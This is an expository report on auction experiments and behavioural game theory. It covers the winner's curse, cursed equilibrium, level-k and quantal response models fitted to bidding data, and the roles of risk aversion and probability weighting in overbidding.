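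A winning bid of b gets a card whose number averages b/2 and which pays 0.75b on average. The winner therefore loses a quarter of her bid on average, so the best bid is zero. Across six sets of sessions, the average bid ranged from 29 to 39, excluding bids over 100. Only 8 to 40 percent of bids were zero, with the highest share among people who had more detailed instructions and had already played a simpler version of the game.

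These bidders faced a computer, so they had no opponent to hold mistaken beliefs about. If we treat the computer as a seller anyway, full cursedness predicts a bid of 37.5. A level-1 bidder who expected a random seller would bid zero, because such a seller would be as likely to accept a low bid as a high one.

Subjects might avoid bidding zero simply because it means sitting out the game, so Charness and Levin also used cards numbered from 20 to 119, for which the best bid is 40. Full cursedness predicts a bid of 62.5. The average bid was 62.57 with brief instructions and 68.44 with more detailed ones.

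The cursed-equilibrium formula came close to the average bid even though bidders had no one else's behavior to misunderstand. Eyster and Rabin suggest a looser interpretation of their model, in which people realize that higher bids succeed more often but don't think through why. Charness and Levin accept that their results are compatible with this interpretation, though not with the model as written.

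But the formula failed in a simpler version of the game, in which half the cards were worth 0 and half were worth 99. A fully cursed bidder thinks that any card she wins will pay 74.25 on average, and that any bid below 99 has a one-in-two chance of winning. She therefore expects to gain about 37 by bidding zero and to lose 24.75 by bidding 99, so she bids zero, as a rational bidder would. Charness and Levin still found a substantial winner's curse.

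They asked another 86 people to choose among lotteries equivalent to four possible bids. These people could see the payoffs directly and didn't have to work out what a successful bid would imply about the card. About 80 percent chose correctly. This suggests that conditional reasoning was a large part of the problem, although choosing from four lotteries is easier in other ways than coming up with a bid.

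### Measuring the two difficulties separately

Ivanov and colleagues point out that a task with one person and a deck of cards is very different from an auction. Koch and Penczynski (2017), in *The Winner's Curse: Conditional Reasoning and Belief Formation*, used a setting closer to an auction, with 182 subjects, and varied the two difficulties independently.

In their first-price auction, one of two bidders gets a signal 3 above the object's value and the other gets a signal 3 below it. A bidder with a signal of 125 knows that the object is worth 122 or 128, and that her rival's signal is 119 or 131. Bids must be within 8 of the bidder's own signal. If both bid the same amount below their signals, the one with the higher signal wins, so a bidder who wins with a signal of 125 gets an object worth 122. In equilibrium, both bid 8 below their signals.

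A second version removes the need to work this out. Both players learn that the object is worth 122 or 128, and the rules state what follows from their bids:

- If the bids are less than 6 apart, each player has an equal chance of winning, and the object is worth 122.
- If one bid is higher by at least 6, it wins, and the object is equally likely to be worth 122 or 128.

The best responses are the same as in the auction, so quantal response noise can't explain a difference between the two versions, as Koch and Penczynski point out.

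Some subjects played against a computer with a known strategy, which removed uncertainty about the opponent. The computer bids its signal in the auction and the midpoint of the two possible values in the other version. The best response is to bid 5.99 below one's own signal in the auction and 5.99 below the midpoint in the other version. In the auction, this bid wins only when one's own signal is the higher one, and it then earns 2.99.

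The table shows how far below the signal or midpoint people bid on average, and how many made a plausible bid. Koch and Penczynski count a bid as plausible if it is 5 to 8 below when the opponent is a person, or 5 to 5.99 below when the opponent is the computer.

| | Human opponent | Computer opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Auction | 1.80 below; 12% plausible | 2.83 below; 43% plausible |
| Consequences stated in the rules | 4.00 below; 39% plausible | 4.18 below; 64% plausible |

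Either kind of help made a large difference in the auction, and both together made a larger one. In the auction against people, 61 percent of winners lost money, compared with 24 percent when bidders had both kinds of help.

Koch and Penczynski also measured these effects on a scale where 0 is optimal play and 1 is random bidding. Bids were at 0.29 when bidders needed neither conditional reasoning nor beliefs about another person. Needing only conditional reasoning added 0.18, and needing only to form beliefs added 0.20. In the ordinary auction, which requires both, bids were at 0.81, which is 0.14 higher than the sum of these figures.

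So beliefs matter, which counts against the broadest reading of Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion. But this doesn't mean people hold the specific beliefs described by level-k or cursed equilibrium. In extra sessions, Koch and Penczynski had teams of two exchange messages about their bids, and only 15 percent of subjects discussed what the other team might do. Many people may overbid without forming any definite belief about their rivals.

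Practice against the computer also helped subjects bid against humans afterward. In the auction, the share of plausible bids against humans rose from 12 to 39 percent, even though the subjects had received no feedback. Koch and Penczynski suggest that this practice gave them a simple first idea of how an opponent might behave.

A possible weakness is that stating the consequences in the rules also removes private signals, so people no longer have to consider what the opponent knows. This shouldn't matter against a computer with a known strategy, and there the share of plausible bids still rose from 43 to 64 percent, though the difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

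The difficulty with conditional reasoning also persisted with experience. In separate sessions with 30 rounds and full feedback, 60 percent of people bid plausibly against humans in the last round of the auction, compared with 90 percent when the rules stated the consequences.

### Making winning less hypothetical

Another way to help bidders with conditional reasoning is to tell them that they have won or are about to win. Moser (2018), in *Hypothetical thinking and the winner's curse*, did this in a second-price auction for an object worth the sum of two bidders' signals. After bidding, people in the treatment group learned whether their bid was winning, but not how much they would gain or lose. They could then change their bid.

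A cursed bidder has no reason to change her bid after learning whether she won. She bid the highest price at which she thought winning was worthwhile, given what she believed a rival's bid would reveal. From winning or losing, she learns only whether the price is below or above that limit.

In practice, bidders who learned that they had won lowered 78.7 percent of their bids with low signals and 42.3 percent of their bids with high signals. As in Avery and Kagel's auction, naive bidders overbid only with low signals, so lowering a bid makes sense only then. The gap suggests that learning they had won made some people think about what winning implied. But the share of bids lowered with high signals suggests that others lowered any bid that had won. Most people who learned that they had lost raised their bids whatever their signals were, perhaps because they disliked losing.

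Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2015), in *Separating Bayesian Updating from Non-Probabilistic Reasoning*, used a gentler hint. Six people bid for an object, each with a signal within 24 units of its value, in one of three formats:

- In an active-clock Dutch auction, the price falls until someone stops the clock, and that person buys at that price.
- In a silent-clock version, the clock keeps running until everyone has stopped it, and nobody knows who was first.
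- In an ordinary first-price auction, people enter sealed bids.

All three auction formats are strategically equivalent, so equilibrium, cursed equilibrium, level-k and quantal response each predict the same bids in every format, as long as χ, the mix of levels and the noise don't change. But a bidder about to stop an active clock can see that nobody else has stopped it yet, which strongly suggests that the other signals are lower.

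Bidders lost an average of 2.38 units with the active clock, 7.04 with the silent clock and 5.74 with sealed bids. One active-clock session used signals within 12 units of the value, which would tend to make losses smaller. But Levin and colleagues found that bidders also reduced their bids more with the active clock relative to the spread of signals. The clock made no difference in similar private-value auctions, where bidders learn nothing bad about the object's worth by winning.

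Even with the hint, people lost money. A bidder can realize that winning is bad news without working out how bad. In this auction, the object is worth on average about 17 units less than the highest signal, which is probably a bigger difference than most people would guess.

Levin and colleagues tested both abilities with card puzzles before the auctions. In one, a card is either black on both sides or black on one side and white on the other. People see one side and estimate the chance that the hidden side is black. If the visible side is black, the answer is two thirds, not one half. People who did better on the probability puzzles, or on the puzzles that tested other kinds of reasoning, reduced their bids more in the common-value auctions, even after controlling for college admission test scores. Neither ability affected bids in the private-value auctions.

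### A difficulty for the reasoning explanation

A more recent result suggests that problems with conditional reasoning don't fully explain overbidding either. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares ordinary common-value auctions with strategically equivalent auctions in which the uncertainty is about a probability instead of a value, such as an auction for a ticket with a known prize but an unknown chance of winning it. People overbid substantially in the common-value auctions, but bids in the common-probability auctions were consistent with equilibrium.

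The paper traces the difference between the two auctions to how people estimate what the object is worth, and finds that they bid similarly in both once it accounts for those estimates. If people overbid only because they can't reason about winning, they should have had the same trouble in both auctions.

Using r(x) as a naive bidder's estimate assumes that bidders correctly judge what their signals imply about an object's value. If they don't, a bid above v(x,x) could reflect an inflated estimate, a failure to account for what winning implies about the value, or both.

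### Why the cause matters for inferring values

Two explanations can predict the same bids in one auction but different bids after a change in what people know. For example, in the second-price Kagel–Levin auction with four bidders and signals within $12 of the value, random level-1 bidders and people who never think about what winning means both bid their full signals, so a bid of $100 implies a signal of $100 under either explanation.

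Suppose the auctioneer publishes past bids alongside the signals behind them, so everyone learns how closely the two are related. A bidder whose only problem was a mistaken belief about that relationship will at first respond by bidding $8 below her signal, so a $100 bid will imply a signal of $108. A bidder who doesn't consider what winning implies will keep bidding her full signal, so a $100 bid will still imply a signal of $100. An analyst who inferred signals correctly before the change but attributed the overbidding to the wrong cause will now misread the signal by $8.

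Changing from sealed bids to a falling clock can have the opposite effect. Bidders learn nothing new about how their rivals behave, but the clock prompts them to consider what winning implies about the item's value. An analyst who estimated χ from sealed bids and assumed it stayed the same would expect too much overbidding with the clock and infer signals that were too low.

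## What changes when all three models are given the same kind of noise?

With the same kind of noise, the three models become hard to tell apart. Camerer and colleagues combined the same logit errors with equilibrium, cursed and level-k beliefs and fitted every combination to one set of bids. They could not assign about two thirds of the bidders to any one model. The estimates still differ, though. When all bidders are assumed to have the same precision, they respond more than three times as sharply to payoffs under level-k as under QRE, and the estimated cursedness is far lower than in most of the studies that left noise out of bidders' beliefs.

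Crawford and Iriberri's earlier comparison didn't include QRE, and its level-2 bidders didn't allow for their rivals' errors, as Camerer and colleagues' do.

### The experiment at Caltech

The experiment repeated one treatment of Ivanov and colleagues' maximum-value auction with 46 students at the California Institute of Technology, using the same instructions and software. Each student bid once for every signal from 0 to 10, first against other students (part I) and then against her own earlier bids, which she could see (part II). Each part produced 506 bids.

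The Caltech students bid much less wildly than the Ohio State students had. Only 12 of their 1,012 bids were above 10, the most the object could be worth, and none of the students lost money in the auctions, compared with 28 percent in the same treatment at Ohio State.

Bidders still overbid, in a pattern that Camerer and colleagues compare to a hockey stick. For signals below 5, the median bid stayed between about 3 and 5 and barely rose with the signal. For signals above 5, the median bid was slightly above the signal and rose with it. The pattern was much the same in part II, where the median of all bids rose slightly, from 5.1 to 6.0, although a bidder who had overbid in part I had reason to bid less in part II.

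Students' bids differed widely, which the medians don't show. Someone who always bids her signal would bid 5 on average. 24 percent of the students averaged less than that, and 41 percent averaged more than 6.

### Why noise produces this pattern

Recall that against a rival who bids her signal, only underbidding is costly. Suppose your signal is x and you bid d below it, with both numbers whole. You then lose to rivals whose signals lie between your bid and your signal, and you lose half the ties with rivals whose signals equal your bid. Adding up the missed profits gives an average cost of

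d²/22.

This cost doesn't depend on your signal, but a lower signal leaves less room to bid below it. With a signal of 1, the lowest possible bid is zero, which costs only about 0.05 units. At λ = 3.59, the estimate for basic QRE, a bid of 1 is about 1.2 times as likely as a bid of zero. With a signal of 10, a bid of 5 costs 1.14 units, and a bid of 10 is about 59 times as likely as a bid of 5. Noisy bidders therefore seldom bid far below a high signal, but with a low signal they have almost no reason to prefer one bid to another.

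Those low-signal bidders have a reason to avoid enormous bids only because their rivals are noisy and overbid too. Suppose a rival bids 5 when her signal is 5 or less and bids her signal when it is higher, which is roughly the pattern in the data. If your signal is 0, every bid below 5 earns you nothing, and every bid above 5 loses 1.36 units on average, because you sometimes pay 5 for an object worth less. You might therefore bid anything up to 5, but you have a reason not to bid more. The loss from bidding above 5 falls to 0.45 units with a signal of 4 and to zero with a signal of 5.

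Low-signal bids scatter over the same range whatever the exact signal, so the median bid is flat. High-signal bids start near the signal because bidding much lower is expensive. This account doesn't require bidders to misunderstand the auction, although it doesn't rule that out.

### How Camerer and colleagues fitted the models

Each model was estimated twice, once with a single precision λ for all students and once with a separate λ for each student. Rogers and colleagues developed the version of QRE with separate precisions. The cursed models add one degree of cursedness, χ, shared by all students. The level-k models include levels 0 to 3, and one more parameter, τ, determines their Poisson shares.

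The researchers needed to know what each bidder expected her rivals to do in order to calculate the expected payoff of a bid. In QRE these expectations are correct, so the rivals' actual bids are a good estimate of them. Camerer and colleagues credit this idea to Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu. For example, the chance of winning with a bid of 6 is the share of all part I bids below 6, plus half the share at 6. The researchers estimated the expected price and the expected value of the object from the same bids and the signals of the bidders who made them.

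The cursed models use the same data, because cursed bidders are also right about how high their rivals bid.

Level-k bidders have mistaken beliefs, so the analyst can't infer those beliefs from real bids. Camerer and colleagues instead calculated them from the bids the model predicts for the level below.

This difference makes the comparison a little uneven, because beliefs about rivals' bids come from the data in QRE and the cursed models but from the model's own assumptions in level-k. On the other hand, the QRE estimates need not satisfy the full equilibrium condition, since the bids predicted at the estimated λ can differ from the observed bids used to calculate payoffs. *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) explains that, in general, using observed choices saves the analyst from solving for an equilibrium, or choosing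 among several, but carries the sampling error in those choices into the estimates.

The researchers also grouped the bids, in steps of 0.50 up to 12 and in wider steps above that. Students could bid any amount up to a million in whole cents, so someone who chose among all permitted bids with equal probability would bid 10 or less about once in 100,000 auctions. The log-likelihood that Camerer and colleagues report for random bidding, −1,799.0, instead matches choosing among 35 groups with equal probability. Most of those groups lie at or below 12, so even random bidding looks fairly sensible.

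### The fit of the six models

The table gives four measures of fit for the bids in part I. Lower is better for the first three and higher is better for φ.

| Model | Minus log-likelihood | AIC | BIC | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRE, one λ | 1,447.8 | 2,897.6 | 2,899.4 | 0.40 |
| QRE, individual λ | 1,317.6 | 2,727.2 | 2,811.3 | 0.54 |
| Cursed, one λ | 1,440.4 | 2,884.8 | 2,888.5 | 0.41 |
| Cursed, individual λ | 1,289.7 | 2,673.4 | 2,759.3 | 0.58 |
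| Level-k, one λ | 1,346.3 | 2,696.6 | **2,700.3** | 0.51 |
| Level-k, individual λ | **1,280.9** | **2,655.8** | 2,741.7 | **0.59** |

BIC is the Bayesian information criterion, which Crawford and Iriberri also used. AIC, the Akaike information criterion, is similar but has a different penalty. φ measures how well a model predicts how often each bid occurs at each signal, on a scale from 0 for random bidding to 1 for a perfect prediction.

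Level-k ranks first on every measure. The version with individual precisions is best by AIC, while the version with a single precision is best by BIC because BIC penalizes the 45 additional precisions more heavily.

The published BIC figures count 46 observations, one for each student. Counting all 506 bids raises the penalty for each parameter and widens single-precision level-k's lead over the individual version from about 41 points to about 149. QRE with one λ would then also score better than QRE with 46. I don't think either count is clearly right, because one student's eleven bids are neither independent nor equivalent to a single observation.

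Giving each student her own precision in QRE makes a typical bid 29 percent more probable. Adding cursedness raises the probability by another 6 percent, and replacing the cursed beliefs with level-k beliefs raises it by only 2 percent more. The difference between the cursed and level-k models is not significant under Vuong's test, a formal test for comparing such models. Level-k is significantly better than QRE under the same test when both models give each student her own precision.

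Camerer and colleagues also looked for the best model for each student, using the versions with individual precisions. They required a model to fit significantly better than both of the others. Cursed equilibrium met this standard for eight students, QRE for five and level-k for two, even though level-k has the best overall fit. No model met it for the other 31 students, and that number rises to 38 at a stricter significance level of 1 percent.

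### The same bids, different bidders

Models that fit this similarly can still describe different people. Here are the estimates behind the table.

| Beliefs | Single λ | Individual λ: lower quartile, median, upper quartile | Other parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRE | 3.59 | 3.40, 5.12, 8.70 | none |
| Cursed | 3.66 | 3.05, 6.55, 11.81 | χ = 0.1 with a single λ, 0.2 with individual λ |
| Level-k | 12.93 | 3.82, 11.06, 47.51 | levels 0 to 3: 9, 25, 34 and 31% with a single λ; 4, 17, 34 and 45% with individual λ |

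When the expected profits of two bids differ by a tenth of a unit, or 5 cents, the better bid is 1.4 times as likely as the worse one at λ = 3.59. Under level-k, where λ = 12.93, it is 3.6 times as likely, which makes the same students look much more careful.

The estimated λ is higher in level-k than in single-precision QRE partly because QRE has only noise to explain why people bid differently. Level-k can attribute some of the variation to different beliefs, and its level 0 accounts for some of the most random bids. The remaining errors are smaller, which implies a higher λ. Part of the difference may also come from how much bidders think they would lose by making an error. As in Crawford and Iriberri's first-price data, a bidder with mistaken beliefs may think she would lose less, so a higher λ is needed to explain her choices.

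Differences in beliefs and differences in precision partly substitute for each other. Level-k fits better than QRE by 101.5 log points when everyone has the same precision λ, but by only 36.7 when each student has her own. Allowing individual precisions also lowers the share of students at level 0 from 9 to 4 percent, presumably because the model can now treat some apparently random bidders as reasoning bidders with a low λ.

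The large share at level 3 makes sense because the best bids for that level form a hockey stick even without noise. A level-3 bidder believes that rivals with signals from 0 to 5 bid anything below 5, so when she beats a low bid, she learns only that the rival's signal is in that range. With a signal of 0, the object is then worth 2.50 on average, and she bids 2.50. Her bid rises to only 4.17 at a signal of 4, and from 5 upward she bids her signal. I would hesitate to conclude that nearly half of the students reasoned three steps ahead, because noisy bidders with correct beliefs produce a similar curve.

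### Care and stakes

Logit choices reveal only the product of λ and payoff, so one must be fixed to estimate the other. Camerer and colleagues knew the payoffs, so they fixed those and estimated λ. Someone trying to learn what bidders want might instead fix λ and estimate the payoffs.

Suppose an analyst assumes that λ is 3.59 and asks how much a unit of profit matters to these students. If she uses QRE, she will conclude that it matters as much as the 50 cents it pays. If she uses level-k and keeps the estimated beliefs and level shares, the product of λ and the weight on a unit of profit must be 12.93. She will then conclude that each unit matters 12.93/3.59, or about 3.6, times as much, as if it paid $1.80. She will be right either way that the students want to make money, but her estimates of how much they care will be very different.

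The ratio varies across bidders. When each bidder has their own precision, the lower quartile is only slightly higher under level-k than under QRE, but the median is about twice as high and the upper quartile about 5.5 times as high. The choice of model therefore matters most for bidders who respond sharply to payoffs, whose bids should be the most informative.

### Why so little cursedness?

The estimates of χ are much lower than Eyster and Rabin's, which were mostly between 0.4 and 0.65 for Kagel–Levin auctions with four or more bidders. Those auctions were different, but the way Camerer and colleagues handled noise probably explains part of the gap.

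Without noise, a cursed bidder with a signal of 0 in the maximum-value auction bids 5χ. Median bids for low signals are roughly between 3 and 5, which would require a χ between 0.6 and 1. At the estimated values of 0.1 and 0.2, cursedness alone produces bids of only 0.5 and 1. Most of the overbidding in the fitted models therefore comes from noise, including the bidder's sensible response to other bidders' noise.

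The remaining cursedness is statistically significant, and Camerer and colleagues consider it real but fairly minor. The small χ means that cursedness adds little once the model includes how weakly rivals' actual bids depended on their signals. It isn't evidence that these students understood what winning implies, since Camerer and colleagues also believe that people commonly fail to work this out.

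The result may also be specific to this auction, where overbidding costs bidders so little that noise easily accounts for it. The same method might find a higher χ in the sum-of-signals auction, where noise probably wouldn't produce bids that look cursed as easily.

### The Ohio State bids

Camerer and colleagues applied the same models to the 108 people in Ivanov and colleagues' two main treatments, who had made 1,188 bids in part I. These data are far more extreme. Twenty-seven percent of the subjects bid 100 or more at least once, and 2.27 percent of the bids were exactly a million.

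| | Caltech | Ohio State |
|---|---|---|
| Single λ in QRE | 3.59 | 0 |
| Median individual λ in QRE | 5.12 | 1.30 |
| χ, with individual λ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Level-k shares, levels 0 to 3, with individual λ | 4, 17, 34, 45% | 8, 24, 35, 33% |
| φ for QRE, cursed and level-k, with individual λ | 0.54, 0.58, 0.59 | 0.56, 0.59, 0.61 |

The zero in the first row means that QRE with a single precision, λ, does no better than random bidding. This is because of the million-unit bids. If rivals bid a million 2.27 percent of the time, anyone else who does so will sometimes tie with them, win half the ties and pay a million, at an average cost of more than 11,000 units. Even at λ = 0.01, a bid that expensive should almost never occur, yet some people made it. With the same λ for everyone, QRE can fit those bids only by treating all bidding as random.

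When precision is estimated separately for each subject, a quarter of the subjects have a λ of 4.51 or more, so they respond to payoffs about as sharply as many of the Caltech students. The bottom quarter have a λ of 0.12 or less and hardly respond at all. Without these individual estimates, an analyst would conclude that no bid in the data carries information about the bidder's signal or how much money matters to her.

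With individual precisions, the models rank in the same order at both universities: level-k first, then cursed equilibrium, then QRE. But the parameters differ between the two groups, even though both faced the same auction. χ is 0.2 in one and 0.5 in the other, which raises the error-free cursed bid for a signal of 0 from 1 to 2.50. The Ohio State students may have been more cursed, or χ may reflect overbidding that the logit errors describe badly.

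### Forecasting the second part

A model with 46 or more parameters might fit the bids in part I only because it is flexible. To guard against this, Camerer and colleagues used each student's λ from part I to forecast her bids in part II, without re-estimating anything. For each possible bid, they calculated the expected payoff against that student's own earlier bids and put it into the logit formula.

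The forecasts had the right hockey-stick shape and, like the real bids, did not fall between the two parts. But they were too high for some signals, especially the high ones. A student who bid her signal throughout part I has a very high λ, and in part II she faces an opponent who also bids her signal. Every bid at or above her signal is then equally good, so the model spreads her forecast bids over all of them. The cursed version overshot somewhat less than QRE.

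The researchers' benchmark was a model in which everyone makes nearly the best bid against her own past bids, with λ set at 70. QRE's forecasts with individual precisions beat this benchmark by more than 20 log points for 36 of the 46 students. The two models did about equally well for the other ten, who were best responding or close to it. At Ohio State, QRE's forecasts did better for 93 of the 108 subjects.

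The benchmark is easy to beat, however. Its log-likelihoods for those 36 Caltech students ranged from −60 to −513 per person. Completely random bidding would score −39, which is better than the benchmark for every student. QRE's log-likelihoods for the same students ranged from −28 to −63, so at least one of its forecasts was worse than random. These results are good evidence that most people don't come close to best responding to their own bids, but weaker evidence that QRE predicts those bids well.

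The forecasts also provide little evidence about beliefs, because each student knows how her opponent in part II bids. In line with Costa-Gomes and Shimoji's objection, Camerer and colleagues' level-k forecasts use the precisions from part I but not the levels. For QRE, the forecasts test the noisy responses but not the equilibrium. Only the cursed version still includes a mistake about the opponent in part II, because it assumes that people overlook the link between bids and signals even when the bids are their own.

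The forecasts do test whether a person's precision stays the same from one task to the next. This is useful to know, although the tasks were minutes apart and had the same signals and stakes. A tougher test would compare these forecasts with the forecast that everyone repeats her bids from part I. That forecast might do quite well without any model of how people choose, since the overall distribution of bids hardly changed.

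### Can QRE fit anything?

Haile and colleagues prove that QRE can fit any behavior in a single game, even under fairly strict limits on the errors. The result holds if the errors are independent but have different distributions, or if they have the same distribution but depend on each other.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give an example of the second kind. One option pays 1 and another pays 2. The error on the better option is a number drawn evenly between 0 and 20. The error on the worse option is the same number plus 2, minus 20 if the result is above 20. Both errors are spread evenly between 0 and 20, but the player chooses the worse option 90 percent of the time, because that is how often its error is larger by 2, which more than makes up for its lower payoff.

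If known payoffs don't rule out any behavior, then choices in a single game would contain no information about unknown payoffs, as Haile and colleagues point out. They add that this hardly matters in experiments, where the researcher sets the payoffs. But it is a serious problem for anyone trying to infer bidders' values from bids alone.

Goeree and colleagues defend the usual logit errors and also propose four conditions that any sensible version of QRE should meet, all of which the logit formula satisfies. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, the chances must change smoothly with payoffs, raising an option's payoff must make it more likely to be chosen, and better options must be more likely to be chosen than worse ones.

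These conditions can rule out a lot of possible behavior. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In Goeree and colleagues' version, the first player wins 9 instead of 1 when both choose one particular side. In Nash equilibrium, the larger prize doesn't change how often she chooses that side, because the other player adjusts to keep her indifferent. Under the four conditions, she must choose it at least half the time and the other player must choose it between a sixth and half of the time, which leaves only a sixth of the possible combinations of choice frequencies. In laboratory experiments, players do choose a side more often when it pays them more.

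The Ohio State bids are even more direct evidence against the claim that logit QRE fits everything. When all bidders shared one precision, the estimate was λ = 0, meaning the model did no better than random bidding. Giving each bidder a separate precision fixed this but added 107 parameters. So I think Camerer and colleagues are right that logit QRE can fail, but their critics are also right to ask how much of its success comes from added flexibility.

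The restrictions may also be wrong. Haile and colleagues suggest that similar options might have similar errors, whereas logit treats the errors on bids of 5.00 and 5.50 as unrelated. If an analyst splits one group of bids into two equally good ones, logit gives the pair twice the probability that the single group had. Because payoffs are so flat in the maximum-value auction, the predicted bids there depend partly on how the analyst groups the bids.

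People might not always choose better options more often, either. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, three options pay 1, 2 and 3, and only the errors on the worst option vary widely. People would then choose the worst and best options about half the time each and almost never choose the middle one. Goeree and colleagues know of no systematic evidence that people behave this way, but the errors in the example aren't absurd.

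The size of errors may also depend on the stakes. A 25-cent mistake is unlikely in a decision about pennies and common in a decision about hundreds of dollars. The usual logit formula doesn't account for this, and researchers often estimate a new λ for each version of a game. The stakes stayed the same in part II, so its forecasts avoid the problem but can't show whether a λ estimated from one auction would work in another with larger prizes.

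Observing the same people in several games makes QRE easier to test, provided their errors follow the same distribution in every game. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) tests QRE this way with a series of matching-pennies games. It rejects QRE for the pooled data but can't reject quantal responses for over half of the subjects when each is tested individually.

Hoelzemann and colleagues also used matching pennies, with 50 people in each role and 200 rounds. They let the utility function and the errors take almost any form, and rejected quantal response for 30 percent of participants, compared with 70 percent under more conventional assumptions. When they simulated 2,000 choices by level-k players, their test rejected quantal response almost every time, so the model can still be refuted even with flexible errors.

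Their data strongly rejected the logit formula, however. People made more small errors and more very large ones than logit predicts, and fewer medium-sized ones. A mixture of careful and careless people would produce this pattern, which fits with how much the models of the auction bids improved when each bidder had their own precision. Participants also tended to choose whichever option was at the top of the screen, an error that no model of their beliefs or payoffs would predict.

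Observing more games can therefore reveal the shape of people's mistakes, but even with this more flexible method, researchers have to fix the scale of utility before they can measure how large those mistakes are.

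## What preferences does overbidding in private-value auctions imply?

Overbidding in private-value auctions is consistent with both risk aversion and pessimism about the chance of winning, and researchers can't tell the two apart from bids alone. When they also ask bidders to estimate their chance of winning, the answers suggest that both contribute to overbidding.

Cursed equilibrium predicts no overbidding in private-value auctions, yet people regularly bid above the risk-neutral equilibrium in first-price ones. This overbidding must come from noise, mistaken beliefs about rivals, or a preference for something other than expected money.

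### Two auctions with the same equilibrium

Goeree and colleagues ran a first-price auction with two bidders, whole-dollar bids and a coin flip to settle ties. In one treatment, each bidder's value was equally likely to be $0, $2, $4, $6, $8 or $11; in the other, the possible values were $0, $3, $5, $7, $9 and $12, again equally likely. The equilibrium bids are $0, $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5 in both treatments, but the costs of bidding too much or too little differ. The table shows the expected profit against a rival who makes the equilibrium bids.

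| | Bid $3 | Bid $4 (equilibrium) | Bid $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $8, low-value treatment | $2.92 | $3.00 | $2.75 |
| Value of $9, high-value treatment | $3.50 | $3.75 | $3.67 |

In the low-value treatment, bidding a dollar too much costs 25 cents and bidding a dollar too little costs about 8 cents. The high-value treatment reverses these costs. The figures apply at every value except the lowest and highest in each treatment.

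If noise were the only source of error, people should tend to underbid in the low-value treatment and overbid in the high-value one. Instead, they overbid in both, although they did so more in the high-value treatment.

### Adding risk aversion to noise

Goeree and colleagues therefore combined QRE with risk aversion. In their model, a profit of m dollars has utility m^(1 − r), apart from a constant. A risk-neutral bidder has r = 0, and for a bidder with r = 0.5, utility rises with the square root of profit.

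If the bidder with a value of $8 raises her bid from $4 to $5, her profit from winning falls from $4 to $3, but her chance of winning rises from 75 to 92 percent. Her expected profit falls, but with square-root utility her expected utility rises from 1.50 to 1.59, so she prefers to bid $5.

Their choice rule also differs from the logit formula. A bidder with value v makes bid b with probability

Pr(b|v) = EU(b)^(1/μ) / Σ EU(a)^(1/μ),

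where EU is expected utility and a smaller μ means less noise. The estimates were μ = 0.08 and r = 0.55, according to Armantier and Treich (2006), in *Overbidding in Independant Private-Values Auctions and Misperception of Probabilities*. At that level of noise, a bid with 10 percent less expected utility than another is about a quarter as likely. Goeree and colleagues found similar parameters in both treatments, and the model closely matched the whole distribution of bids as well as the averages.

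This choice rule depends on the ratio between expected utilities, so multiplying every payoff by 20 leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, whereas in the logit formula with a fixed λ it would make errors much rarer. Holt and Laury report that when Vernon Smith and James Walker multiplied auction payoffs by 5, 10 and 20, overbidding rose slightly, though not significantly. This result is evidence against logit noise with a fixed λ as the main cause of overbidding, but it is compatible with Goeree and colleagues' model, in which neither the noise nor the risk aversion depends on the size of the payoffs.

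### Joy of winning

Goeree and colleagues also tried a model in which people enjoy winning. It fit reasonably well, but significantly worse than risk aversion.

A likely reason is that a fixed pleasure in winning affects bidders with low values as much as those with higher ones. A bidder with a value of $8, facing a rival who bids as in equilibrium, will raise her bid from $4 to $5 only if the pleasure of winning is worth more than $1.50 to her. But that much pleasure would also lead a bidder with a value of $2 to bid the full $2 instead of $1. Risk aversion would not lead her to bid her full value, because she would make no profit if she won.

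Armantier and Treich repeated the low-value auction and found the pattern that risk aversion predicts. In their first treatment, people made the equilibrium bid about 95 percent of the time when their value was $2, 12 percent when it was $8, and 6 percent when it was $11.

Risk aversion can't explain the overbidding in second-price auctions with private values, though, because bidding one's value is the best strategy there regardless of one's attitude to risk. Enjoyment of winning could explain it, but so could a misunderstanding of the rules.

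### Why probability weighting looks like risk aversion

People may also act as if their chance of winning were lower than it is. Goeree and colleagues allowed for this with a probability weighting function. The estimated function roughly squared the true probability, so a bidder with a 50 percent chance of winning acted as if it were 25 percent.

This is almost the same model as risk aversion. If P is the chance of winning, a risk-averse bidder chooses b to maximize

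(v − b)^(1 − r) · P(b).

Raising this expression to the power 1/(1 − r) doesn't change which bid is best, and gives

(v − b) · P(b)^(1/(1 − r)).

A risk-neutral bidder who distorts probabilities would maximize exactly this expression. With r = 0.5, the exponent on P is 2. The noise doesn't separate the two models either, since μ can be rescaled to give every bid the same probability under both. The equivalence depends on a loser's payoff being zero and on these particular functions, but both assumptions are standard in this literature.

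However, the estimated weighting function is unusual. In studies of individual choices, people typically overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, but squaring reduces every probability between 0 and 1, including the small ones.

### Inferring a value from a bid of 0.5

This example was calculated for this report and doesn't come from any of the experiments. Suppose two people bid in a first-price auction, and their values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. One of them bids 0.5, and the problem is to infer what the object is worth to her.

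| Assumption about both bidders | Equilibrium bid | Value behind a bid of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | v/2 | 1.00 |
| Utility is the square root of profit | 2v/3 | 0.75 |
| Risk neutral, but squares the chance of winning | 2v/3 | 0.75 |
| Risk neutral, with a joy of winning worth 0.1 | v/2 + 0.1 | 0.80 |

In the first row, if the rival bids half her value, a bid of b wins with probability 2b, and the expected payoff (v − b) · 2b is largest at b = v/2. With square-root utility, the rival bids two thirds of her value, so a bid of b wins with probability 1.5b, and the expected utility √(v − b) · 1.5b is largest at b = 2v/3. With the joy of winning, both bidders act as if the object were worth 0.1 more to them, which raises both bids by the full 0.1.

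An analyst who assumes risk neutrality would overestimate the square-root bidder's value by a third. If r is 0.55, as Goeree and colleagues estimate, the value is 0.725.

Level-k can't explain overbidding when values are uniform. Level-0 bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whether level 0 bids at random over that range or bids its value. A risk-neutral level-1 bidder who bids b therefore wins with probability b, so she bids v/2. A level-2 bidder expects her rival to bid v/2 and does the same, as does every higher level. The inferred value is 1.00, as in equilibrium.

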